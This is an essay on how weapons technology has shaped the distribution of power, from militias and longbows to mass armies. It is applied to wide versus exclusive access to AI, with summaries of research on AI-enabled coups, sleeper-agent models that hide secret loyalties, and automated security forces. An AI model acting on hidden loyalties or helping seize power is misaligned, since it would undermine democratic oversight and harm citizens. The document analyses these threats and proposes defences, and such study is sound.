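### The right to resist and its critics

Some American gun-rights advocates reject the state's monopoly of force. They read the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, as a guarantee that individuals can resist a tyrannical government. David Kopel, a legal scholar who supports gun rights, makes a version of this argument in Constituting America's *Federalist No. 46* (2010). In his reading, Madison thought a tyrant's army would fail because the entire American population had firearms.

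Horwitz and Anderson, who support gun control, call this view insurrectionism. They point out that its supporters often quote Madison's line about half a million armed citizens but leave out the end of the sentence, which says that trusted governments would unite and lead them. Colonial militias also mustered regularly and kept track of who had weapons and gunpowder. Without such records, a commander would not know whom to call or what ammunition to bring. A right to serve in such a militia is therefore compatible with the regulation that many gun-rights groups oppose.

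The two authors also ask who decides when a government has become tyrannical. A tax or a weapons ban may seem tyrannical to a minority and reasonable to everyone else, and an armed minority that acts on its own judgement overrides other people's votes. In 1794 local militia units attacked the home of an inspector who enforced the federal whiskey tax, and about 6,000 men then gathered near Pittsburgh to oppose the tax. Some of them compared their cause to the Revolution. President Washington sent a larger militia force, more than 10,000 men from eastern Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, and the leaders fled.

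The Supreme Court has treated citizen militias differently over time. In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), it held that private groups had no right to organise and drill with rifles without legal authorisation. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion described a citizens' militia as a safeguard against tyranny, while conceding that small arms might be useless against bombers and tanks. The ruling allowed people in Washington to keep handguns at home for self-defence, so Horwitz and Anderson overstate it when they say the Court endorsed insurrectionism.

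In defence of an armed population, the law professor Sanford Levinson argues that Weber's definition reflects a German tradition of the strong state, while Americans have distrusted state power and kept ultimate power, including arms, with the people. Daniel Polsby and Don Kates argue that dictators have used the monopoly of force for mass murder. Horwitz and Anderson answer that the Ku Klux Klan and the early Nazis grew strong because governments failed to suppress organised private violence, and that a few more guns would not have saved their victims for long. Their answer is persuasive for the Klan and for the Nazis before 1933, but after that the Nazis controlled the state and used its monopoly of force themselves. Horwitz and Anderson accept that victims of genocide may fight back, and that a monopoly of force is not enough to protect minorities.

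### Controlling an armed agent

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying dilemma the civil-military problematique. As *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes him, a country needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. A force that can defeat a foreign army can usually also defeat its own government. Returning to the subject after three decades, Feaver (2025) restated the aim in *Right or Wrong?* as a military that can protect society without threatening it.

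Governments have tried several devices, and each has a weakness:

| Device | How it restrains the force | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divided command | The US president commands the military, while Congress declares war and makes rules for the forces | Officers may play one authority against the other |
| Rival services | Each can watch or resist the others, as Sforza's and Braccio's mercenary companies did in Italy | Rivals may cooperate badly in war or fight each other |
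| Civilian budgets | Soldiers depend on elected representatives for money | A force with its own income can ignore them |
| Officers drawn from the public | Officers share the interests of the people they might have to fight | They may also share the public's factional quarrels |
| Foreign commanders | A general who cannot hold office has less to gain from a coup, which is why Venice preferred them | A foreigner may change sides |

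Political scientists disagree about the first device. Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, argued that the American division of authority had come to obstruct civilian control by giving officers more than one master, which drew them into politics. He wanted civilians to leave purely military matters to a separate profession, which in return would stay out of politics. The sociologist Morris Janowitz thought military decisions were always political and worried that an isolated army's interests would diverge from society's, so he wanted civilians and officers to decide together.

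Most of these devices protect civilians from ambitious soldiers. They do less to stop a civilian leader from using obedient soldiers against opponents, a danger that loyal AI forces would make more serious. Brooks describes how President Trump dismissed a series of senior officers in 2025 and sent National Guard troops and marines to Los Angeles to support immigration enforcement. In her view, civilians firmly controlled the military at that point, but democracy was still under threat.

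Brooks also argues that the military has lost its near-monopoly on mass coercion to cyberattackers, users of AI and powerful private individuals. Several of her examples, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, show that small groups can do enormous harm, but doing harm is different from making a population obey. Her example of Elon Musk is closer to coercive power. His company runs the Starlink satellite network, which the US military relies on, and he prevented Ukrainian forces from using it for a planned attack by declining to provide service in Crimea. Divided command and civilian control of military budgets do little to constrain a supplier that the government cannot replace.

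### How far a downloaded model resembles a militia musket

Open weights resemble a militia's weapons because many people hold them and no central authority can take them all back. Licensed access resembles a professional force, since a provider or government chooses the users, supervises them and can revoke their access.

The comparison with a militia fails because people who download a model are not organised. Madison's militiamen lived in the same states, served under officers they knew and answered to governments they had elected. People who download a model may have no country or purpose in common, and may even be enemies. A foreign intelligence service can download the same file as a local newspaper. Nobody musters the holders or knows who they are, whereas a colonial militia kept a record of its guns. A million people with copies of a model therefore cannot be counted as a force of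 a million, and Madison's calculation does not apply to them unless something else brings them together.

Smith's argument applies only partly to wide access to AI models. He thought part-time soldiers lacked both skill and discipline. A capable model can supply some of the skill, so a weaver with a copy might do work that once took years of training, but it does not give its users a common plan or a habit of acting together. Some tasks need neither, such as a hospital using a model to repair its own software. Resisting a government that controls the police, the courts and the data centres takes much more coordination.

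Licensed access also differs from a standing army, whose soldiers swear loyalty to a state and answer to its courts-martial. A company that sells access to a model has other customers and its own interests, and it may be foreign. A government that depends on such a company is closer to the Italian cities that hired captains, or to Machiavelli's prince who borrowed troops. Leeson and Piano's study suggests that a ruler might accept the risk of relying on an outsider if he fears his own officials more than he fears the supplier, because a contractor with no stake in local politics may seem safer.

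Existing organisations offer a closer parallel to Madison's state governments. A city, a hospital network or a regional government could run its own copy of an open model, train its staff to use it and agree in advance to help its neighbours. Like the militias, these organisations would have to pay for their equipment, practise together and decide who gives the orders.

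## What comparative and statistical history shows

Most of the history told so far comes from examples that writers picked to illustrate a theory. Other researchers have compared rulers who faced the same choice of weapons, or measured many countries over long periods. Their work shows why it is hard to infer political effects directly from a weapon: rulers often decide which weapons their subjects learn to use, so a weapon that could spread power may be common only where the ruler already felt safe.

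### Why only England relied on the longbow

On 19 July 1333, about 15,000 Scots climbed Halidon Hill to attack an English army of 8,000. English archers shot so many of them that the rest fled, and the English reportedly lost 14 men. Medieval casualty figures are unreliable, but English armies with longbows kept beating larger French and Scottish forces until 1428. France and Scotland still relied on the crossbow. In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (2015), the economists Allen and Leeson asked why they did not adopt the better weapon.

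Their answer is that the longbow made a king safer from foreign armies but less safe from his own nobles. A longbow was cheap and easy to make, but an archer needed years of practice to draw it and shoot quickly. A king who wanted thousands of archers in wartime therefore had to get much of the population practising in peacetime. The skill and the bows then stayed in the villages, where a noble who wanted the throne could recruit archers. A crossbow cost more and was harder to build, but a man could learn to use it quickly, so a king could hire or train a limited number of crossbowmen and leave everyone else without the skill.

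Invented figures show how two sensible kings could choose different weapons. Suppose a king has a 90 per cent chance of surviving his foreign wars with longbows and a 70 per cent chance with crossbows. If he is secure at home, training longbowmen might raise the risk of a successful rebellion from 2 to 4 per cent. His chance of keeping the throne is then about 86 per cent with longbows and 69 per cent with crossbows. For a king with strong rivals at home, the same training might raise the risk from 15 to 45 per cent. His chance of keeping the throne is then about 50 per cent with longbows and 60 per cent with crossbows, so he keeps crossbows even though they are less effective in foreign wars.

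Allen and Leeson support the argument with historical evidence on political stability, reliance on each weapon and relative wealth, across countries and over time. They conclude that only England was stable enough for its kings to take the risk. Noble opposition in France is well documented. Green's *Resistance and Rebellion against King Charles VII of France (1422-1461)* (2023) traces it through the networks of nobles who resisted that king. The chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins directly stated the motive for restricting archery. He wrote that French commoners under Charles VI took it up so successfully that, if they had joined together, they would have been stronger than the princes and nobles. The crown then limited the practice.

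The obvious objection is that England was not very stable. A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016) listed the baronial revolt against Edward II, the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, Henry IV's seizure of the throne and the Wars of the Roses. The reader added that an English law already promoted archery in 1252, which was not a peaceful time either. English rebels removed two kings between 1327 and 1399, while no fourteenth-century French king lost his throne to a rebel. In the Wars of the Roses, rival nobles led longbowmen against each other, as the theory would predict, yet English kings kept requiring their subjects to practise.

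Other readers of the post offered military explanations, pointing out that crossbows suit the defence of walls and ships, and that a country without archers needs decades to produce them but can train crossbowmen in a week. France may have kept the crossbow partly because it had started with it. Stability is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. There is better support for the more modest claim that some rulers gave up military strength because they feared an armed population.

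Italy provides further support, because individual cities changed their policy more than once. Leeson and Piano, who liken their theory of mercenaries to the longbow argument, found that Florence brought citizens back into its army in 1356, during a rare period of calm under a guild government. After the Ciompi revolt of 1378 ended that calm, the city put the mercenary captain John Hawkwood on a permanent retainer. Venice hired mercenaries in 1311, a year after a failed plot to kill its doge, and went back to citizens when the danger passed.

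The longbow also shows that low price and ease of learning, which Quigley combined in his idea of an amateur weapon, can occur separately. It was cheap but took far longer than a few months to master, while the crossbow was expensive but easy to learn. If price alone had mattered, the longbow would have been a popular weapon everywhere, but only people whose king encouraged practice could use it well.

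If secure rulers are more willing to arm their people, political stability may lead to wider ownership of weapons. A historian who finds that countries with armed populations had calmer or more consensual governments therefore can't conclude that arming the population made them so. Comparing countries by how freely their citizens can use powerful AI models would raise the same problem, since confident governments may be the ones that allow free use.

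### Cavalry, iron and the growth of states

A ruler who refuses a weapon risks being conquered by a neighbour who adopts it. In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), the complexity scientist Peter Turchin, with Currie and other colleagues, simulated this pressure over thousands of years on a grid of squares representing Africa and Eurasia. Farming communities begin small and independent, and those next to the Eurasian steppe begin with military technology based on horses. This technology then spreads to their neighbours and makes war more intense. Intense war destroys groups that cannot cooperate on a large scale, so the institutions that hold big states together survive and spread.

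The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where large states stood between 1500 BC and AD 1500. However, a simulation can reproduce a historical pattern for the wrong reasons, especially when its designers adjust it to fit.

In *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues instead used historical records to test 17 possible causes of growth in the size and complexity of states. Their data covered hundreds of past societies and came from Seshat, a databank in which researchers code features of each society. Productive farming and military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry, predicted later growth best. Because the analysis relates each society's condition to what came before it, it gives better evidence about the direction of cause and effect than a simple correlation does.

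The main worry is that an analysis may mistake missing evidence for the absence of a technology or institution, since historians know much less about early societies than later ones. In 2021, *Nature* retracted a different paper based on Seshat after critics showed that its result depended on treating unknown values as absences. The finding on military technology does not rest on that paper, but it relies on the same incomplete databank.

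These results concern the size of states, and a large state can divide power internally in many ways. They also do not fit well with the rule that cheap weapons spread power. Cheap iron helped Greek farmers arm themselves, which Quigley saw as a step towards democracy, but across Africa and Eurasia iron weapons accompanied the growth of large states and empires. A weapon can allow more people to fight even as war between states leaves fewer independent rulers.

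### Railways and the mass army

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2014) examines what allowed governments to put millions of people under arms. It uses data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, and measures the size of each military both in absolute numbers and as a share of the population. The second measure is close to Andreski's participation ratio.

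Before railways, armies could not carry months of food and ammunition. They took food from the surrounding country, so the local harvest limited their size, and an army of a million would soon have starved. Trains could supply such an army, and the telegraph let generals command it. In the late twentieth century, guided missiles let a government hit a distant target without sending large numbers of soldiers, which made a mass army less useful.

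The working version of the study, revised in 2013, uses 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war. Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries, such as geography, would not distort the result. They looked for changes after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war; and 1970, around when effective cruise missiles arrived.

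| Starting date | Change in average wartime military | Change in share of population under arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | No clear change | No clear change |
| 1859 | About 2 million more | 2.1 percentage points higher |
| 1970 | About 1.2 million fewer | 2.0 percentage points lower |

The eighteenth-century average share was 1.6 per cent, so the rise after 1859 more than doubled it. Because many other things changed around those dates, the researchers also measured the technologies themselves. An extra 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more troops, depending on which other factors they accounted for. In countries with cruise missiles, the share of the population under arms was 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points lower.

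The result for 1789 contradicts the common view that revolutionary France invented the mass army by calling the whole nation to fight. France had about 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak in 1747, but they made up only 2.7 per cent of the population, and the share fell to 1.7 per cent a year later. Napoleon let wealthier men pay for substitutes. The French military was 6.6 times as large in 1918 as in 1812, and France mobilised more than 15 per cent of its population in the First World War. National feeling may still have mattered once trains could supply the volunteers and conscripts it produced. Literacy, a rough measure of national feeling, was associated with larger armies only where the railway network was extensive.

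States might have built railways because they already planned large armies, rather than raising large armies because they had railways. In reply, the researchers cite work by the economic historian Dan Bogart on the years 1860 to 1912, which found that governments that expected war tended to take over railway companies, but that nationalised networks then grew more slowly than private ones. The link between railways and army size also holds when Germany and Russia, where military planning is the greatest concern, are excluded. It appears in a broader sample of 60 countries too, though the effect there is much smaller.

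Comparing Britain's army with its navy is another way to check the effect of railways. The army grew by 1,231 per cent between 1813 and 1917, while the navy, which could not use railways at the front, grew by a little over 150 per cent. Railways cannot account for all of that gap, because the First World War was mainly a land war for Britain.

The evidence that missiles led to smaller armies is weaker than the evidence that railways led to larger ones. When both world wars are left out, the link between missiles and smaller forces disappears, while the link between railways and larger forces mostly remains. Great powers have also fought few large wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons arrived in the same period, so either could help explain the smaller forces. It is reasonable to conclude that railways made mass armies possible, but it is too early to say how much precision weapons contributed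 to their decline.

Railways do not fit Orwell's division between cheap popular weapons and expensive tyrannical ones. They were too expensive for ordinary households to own, and the state decided where the trains went in wartime. Yet they brought more people into armies than any cheap firearm had. The political result depended on whether these soldiers could demand something in return for their service.

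### Conscripts and voters

One theory described earlier says that they could, because a ruler who needs recruits has to offer them rights. If it is right, wider conscription should tend to come before wider voting. Onorato and colleagues give dates for universal conscription, by which they mean a system that did not exempt property owners or let men buy a replacement. Setting those dates beside the years in which men gained the vote produces no consistent order:

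| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for all or nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 for the national parliament; equal votes in Prussia from 1918 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905, after a brief attempt in 1793 to 1794 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |
| United States | 1917 | White men in most states by the 1850s |

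Prussia, Austria, Japan and Russia conscripted men for about four to six decades before giving nearly all of them the vote. France and the United States introduced the vote first. Conscription was evidently neither necessary for a wide vote nor enough to produce one quickly.

In Italy and Britain the two changes came close together, and the laws linked them. Italy's 1912 reform gave illiterate men the vote at 21 if they had done military service and at 30 if they had not. Britain's 1918 act let men who had served in the war vote at 19 and barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. Lawmakers in both countries treated service as a claim to citizenship, though British campaigners had demanded a wider vote long before the war.

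Broader studies give more weight to the fear of revolt. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski examined extensions of the vote around the world and found that poorer men usually gained it when unrest threatened those in power. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), the economists Aidt and Jensen studied Europe from 1820 to 1938. They used revolutionary events in other countries to measure how threatened a government felt, so as not to confuse the cause of a reform with its effects. They found that such events made an extension of the vote more likely. They also found some evidence that war encouraged reform, but the evidence for the threat of revolution was stronger.

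In the mass-army data, democracies at war had about 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points more of their population under arms than other great powers did, after allowing for railways and other differences. Citizens with a vote may be more willing to fight, or governments that need fighters may grant the vote, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Military service probably strengthened some groups' claim to the vote, but these studies do not support a general rule that mass conscription produces democracy.

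### Modern arsenals and the survival of dictators

If fear of revolt drove reform, weapons that make revolt hopeless should slow it. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) tested this with data on 29 military technologies in all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. They found that weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. A government could therefore buy the latest artillery or aircraft while its population was still poor and mostly rural. In Western Europe, by contrast, the industrial growth that produced better guns also produced the middle and working classes that demanded the vote.

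In their summary of *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender report that, among autocracies with similar income per person, those with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy were only half as likely to become democratic. Resistance to the government made democracy more likely, but only in countries whose weapons had not outpaced their economies. Hariri and Wingender present these findings as support for Orwell's rule.

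The historical evidence supports part of Orwell's rule. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) describes the published version of the data, which now runs to 2023 and records which weapons each country's army or police had in each year. The list includes tanks, jets and armed drones, but also flintlock muskets and breech-loading rifles, which Orwell called democratic. A country scores higher for having more of the listed technologies, whatever they cost. The score measures how modern the state's arsenal is and does not cover weapons owned by citizens.

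It also does not count how many weapons a state had. The researchers argue that armies usually replace their equipment quickly once they adopt a new model. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years. That argument is more convincing for rifles than for fighter jets, since a poor state may own only a handful of jets.

A frightened dictator may buy more weapons, so a simple comparison could confuse the effect of arms with the effect of fear. Hariri and Wingender addressed this by predicting each country's arsenal from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to those nearby. The method works only if the neighbours' weapons affect a country's politics solely through its own weapons. If having neighbours with advanced arms also leads to more war or trade, those could explain the result.

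Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, repeated the analysis for the Institute for Replication. The main findings held when they gave recently adopted weapons more weight than old ones, and when they removed individual countries, regions and decades in turn. They then checked whether the prediction from neighbours' weapons was linked to income, trade or war, by shuffling its values at random 1,000 times. The real link with trade was stronger than all the random ones, and the link with income was stronger than all but one. These links suggest that neighbours' weapons may affect the outcome through other routes too. The check was limited because they did not rebuild the prediction for every shuffle, which would have taken about ten days of computing.

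Advanced arsenals are strongly associated with durable dictatorship, and the claim that the weapons make dictatorships last longer is plausible but less certain. One point of agreement with the longbow study is that military advantage over possible rebels is what matters to a ruler, who can gain it by buying better arms or by keeping the population untrained.

### Armed rebels, unarmed crowds and soldiers who refuse

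None of this shows that rebels are more likely to succeed if they use guns. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. They reported that 53 per cent of mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of violent ones. A country had a 57 per cent chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, compared with less than 6 per cent after a successful violent one.

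They attribute the difference largely to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members and the average violent one about 50,000, because far more people can join a strike or a march than a guerrilla band. A large crowd is more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials. Soldiers who expect to find them there may refuse to shoot, and a government whose soldiers stop obeying it often falls.

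The success rates of violent and peaceful campaigns may partly reflect the conditions in which people choose each method. People may take up arms only where peaceful protest has failed or would be suicidal, and violent campaigns would then fail more often even if the weapons helped. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences such as the type of government, but no statistical adjustment can fully account for what the rebels knew about their chances.

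Critics also dispute the label "nonviolent", because many of the campaigns included riots. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with steps towards political freedom. They also described Egyptian crowds attacking police stations in 2011. The evidence therefore suggests that mass movements without firearms succeed more often than armed rebellions, but it does not show that they must be peaceful to succeed.

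Nonviolent campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8 per cent of violent ones. Average peak participation in nonviolent movements had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent, and governments had learned better ways to divide and monitor them.

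Chenoweth had earlier observed that no government in the data survived a campaign in which 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. A later update identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Bahrain has a Sunni ruling family and a mostly Shia citizenry. Its government had recruited many of its security personnel from Sunni communities abroad, and Saudi troops arrived to support it. Like the mercenaries of Florence, these men had few ties to the protesters.

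It is hard to show that defections cause governments to fall, because soldiers may abandon a government when they see that it is already losing. But the Bahraini case suggests why rulers care who their soldiers are as well as how many they have. An unarmed population can restrain a government whose soldiers might refuse an order, and AI-controlled forces could remove that restraint.

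## Two theories of how AI could concentrate force

Some researchers fear that exclusive access to powerful AI will concentrate force. They expect AI to offer every ruler a security force with even fewer ties to the population than Bahrain's, and whoever keeps the best AI to themselves to gain the most. Others fear that force will become concentrated if anyone can use powerful AI, because attacks will frighten governments into building forms of surveillance and control that no earlier state could have run.

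### How exclusive access could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case against exclusive access in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute that works on AI strategy. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. People who want to seize or keep power have always needed many helpers, and those helpers could refuse.
2. AI will be able to do the helpers' work.
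3. The AI systems that do it may obey one person or a small group, whatever the law requires.
4. Everyone else may lack AI good enough to notice or resist.

The AI they have in mind would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and similar work, and would be far more capable than the systems available when the report appeared in April 2025.

Research on coups supports the claim that plotters need other people, but suggests that only a few have to take an active part. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each unit tries to be on the side it expects to win. Plotters capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, each unit concludes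 that the others have accepted the new government. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old leader.

The plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need other people to keep the country running. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Using AI to reduce this dependence would extend an old practice. Rulers have long hired outsiders for the same purpose, as Florence and Bahrain did, although mercenaries can demand more money or go home.

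Whether AI can replace enough of these helpers depends on how capable and cheap it becomes. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. A copy that never rests works about five times as many hours a year as a person, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 billion to 50 billion workers. This estimate depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, and physical work would also need robots. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1.

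However, a plotter would not have to replace the whole army. Davidson argued in the interview that it would be enough if a tenth of a country's military machines secretly obeyed one person and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule that tells machines to stay out of politics could therefore help the plotter.

The machines' loyalty to one person could be open or secret. Open loyalty could come about through ordinary politics. A head of state who commands the armed forces can ask for robots that follow the commander's orders, and in a crisis a government may buy them before anyone has decided how they should respond to illegal orders. Davidson thinks current US law might allow robots that simply obey the president.

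Secret loyalty would work more like espionage. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI systems. The executive could tell them to train the next generation to serve the executive while appearing to serve everyone. That generation would train its successors the same way, including the ones the army buys. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Forethought accepts that in 2025 such deception was still basic, easy to discover, and hard to plant in a major model unnoticed. The danger grows if methods of hiding a loyalty improve faster than methods of finding one, or if auditors have much weaker AI than the company they audit.

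Forethought gives several reasons to expect a few AI developers to pull far ahead. Training costs are rising, and AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Governments may also merge private projects to keep models away from terrorists and rival states. A company executive could use a model without safeguards months before outsiders got a weaker version. Developers have since reserved strong models for chosen users, as Anthropic did with its Mythos programme in 2026.

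With a large enough lead, a small group might hack military robots that share a flaw, or secretly build an army of drones in automated factories. Less dramatically, an elected leader could carry out an executive coup by gradually removing the limits on the office. Davidson cites Venezuela as a complete example and Hungary as a country moving in that direction. Such leaders usually spend years struggling with courts, legislators and rival parties, and a president with much better AI advice than the opposition would have an advantage at every step.

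The premise that other groups lack comparable AI is the easiest of the four for access policy to change. If several groups have similar AI, they can inspect one another's systems and resist a takeover. Forethought warns that the risk would still be serious, because executives and officials could abuse the positions they hold.

### Automated security forces without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a similar concern without assuming that anyone plans a takeover. It describes two ways in which relying on police, soldiers and spies limits what a government can do to its people. If the government does too much harm to its security forces, or to the population they come from, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints by replacing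 the people in these forces. AI also makes surveillance more extensive, so a state might predict a protest and break it up before it puts any pressure on the government.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states adopt AI because their rivals do, because it costs less than staff, and because machines do not take bribes or form factions. AI may also replace workers as a source of government income. About 60 per cent of US output goes to paying workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that share to fall if AI does most of the work. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as governments that live on oil revenue do today.

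If Kulveit and colleagues are right, wide access can solve only part of the problem. It helps against an actor with an exclusive lead, but once a country has replaced its soldiers with machines, wide access does not restore the soldiers' power to refuse orders. The country could have a dozen competing AI companies and free models for everyone, and still have an automated army that obeys one office. They also doubt that leaders would remain in control, since leaders may come to rely on AI for decisions they cannot follow. Their argument is mainly about incentives, and the comparison with oil states is imperfect because those states still employ human police.

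### Sharing with several institutions and releasing to everyone

Forethought proposes rules, technical checks and shared access. Developers would train models to refuse requests to help with coups or insert hidden loyalties, and their contracts with governments would include similar limits. Auditors would have access to the model and its training data and code to look for hidden loyalties. Security measures would apply to even the most senior executives, and a digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal later tampering. Armies would buy from several suppliers, and no single person would control enough machines to stage a coup.

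These rules leave open who decides what the law requires when, for example, a president and a court disagree. If AI systems follow the intent of the people who wrote their rules, those people gain hidden power. If the systems defer to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If they interpret the text themselves, someone may find a loophole. Forethought has no full solution and recommends testing models in advance on as many awkward cases as possible, including absurd ones.

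Its advice on access varies with the ability in question:

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking and finding software flaws | People who secure critical systems first, then wider groups |
| AI research | Many employees of the developer, outside auditors and safety institutes |
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise many institutions, including rival political parties |

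Several institutions can share a model without its weights being released. If a legislature, an auditor and a ministry all use a hosted model, they can review logs of one another's use while the provider keeps its usual controls. The legislature can have AI as capable as the president's without the same tool reaching a terrorist or a hostile state. Publishing the weights removes those protections. Forethought says that full publication would do most to prevent exclusive access, but recommends stopping short of that for dangerous abilities because of the other risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), want frontier AI to remain available to many parties within and across countries, and want democratic countries to share the data centres.

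Publishing a model also leaves computing power as unequally distributed as before, so Forethought treats concentrated computing power as a danger even when everyone has access to the same model.

Shared access works only if the institutions are independent. A one-party state has no opposition to give the model to, and Forethought says its analysis of remedies applies to democracies. A determined leader might also remove the safeguards one at a time. Forethought responds that other powerful groups would resist losing their access, and that many of the people who might seize power would try only if they happened to get an easy chance.

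### What a supplier can refuse

Forethought's contracts and refusals depend on the supplier keeping control of its model. A company that hosts a model can reject a security ministry's request to rank dissidents for arrest, or cut the ministry off when it discovers what the model is doing. Open release removes the supplier's power to refuse, just as automation removes soldiers' power to refuse orders. A ministry that has downloaded the model needs no permission to use it, and its engineers can train away the refusals.

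The loss matters most where a government cannot build a comparable model and reputable suppliers would refuse to serve it. It matters less in a state that has strong developers of its own or can order a domestic company to comply. A downloaded model also protects a country from the kind of refusal Ukraine's forces received from Starlink.

Open release offers some protection against secret loyalties, because outsiders can examine the weights and keep a copy that the developer cannot alter. But thorough auditors would also want the training data and code, which developers often keep private, and every copy would contain any loyalty planted before release. A release helps citizens against their own government only if their new ability to organise and defend themselves outweighs what the government gains from an AI workforce that no supplier can withdraw.

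### How wide access could provoke the state

The opposite argument also has four premises:

1. Widely available technology will let small groups do intolerable harm before defences catch up.
2. Governments will respond with much more surveillance and control.
3. The new powers will outlast the emergency.
4. Those powers will add more to the state's coercive capacity than wide access added to everyone else's.

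Bostrom makes the most extreme version of the claim about harm in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

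In this "easy nukes" case, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. A ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder what the government was hiding. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers, raided homes and executed people for owning the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because the alternative is a series of civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

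His hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world first left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, and no global authority can settle the most serious conflicts between states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

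Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He suggests that halving that number would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is less than half because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. Suppose the number required is between a thousandth of the present total and the whole of it, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the attackers then prevents the catastrophe only if the required number is more than half the present total. A halving covers about 0.3 of the three factors of ten in the range, so the chance of that is 10 per cent. If the range covers six factors of ten, the chance is 5 per cent.

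The same reasoning applies to access. If a model made mass destruction easy, halving the number of people who could use it would achieve little. A restriction would have to cut that number by a much larger factor.

Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects suspicious activity. He calculates that this system would cost about $140 per person a year, which in total is less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would be necessary because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others, and because states themselves might use a new weapon if striking first gave them a large advantage.

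He does not recommend building this system on balance, and he acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion. He also points out that a government could not build it in time if a dangerous discovery gave only hours or days of warning. The system might therefore have to exist in advance, perhaps on standby, so power could be concentrated before any attack. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making mass destruction easier and warned against relying too much on governance.

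### Hammond's AI Leviathan

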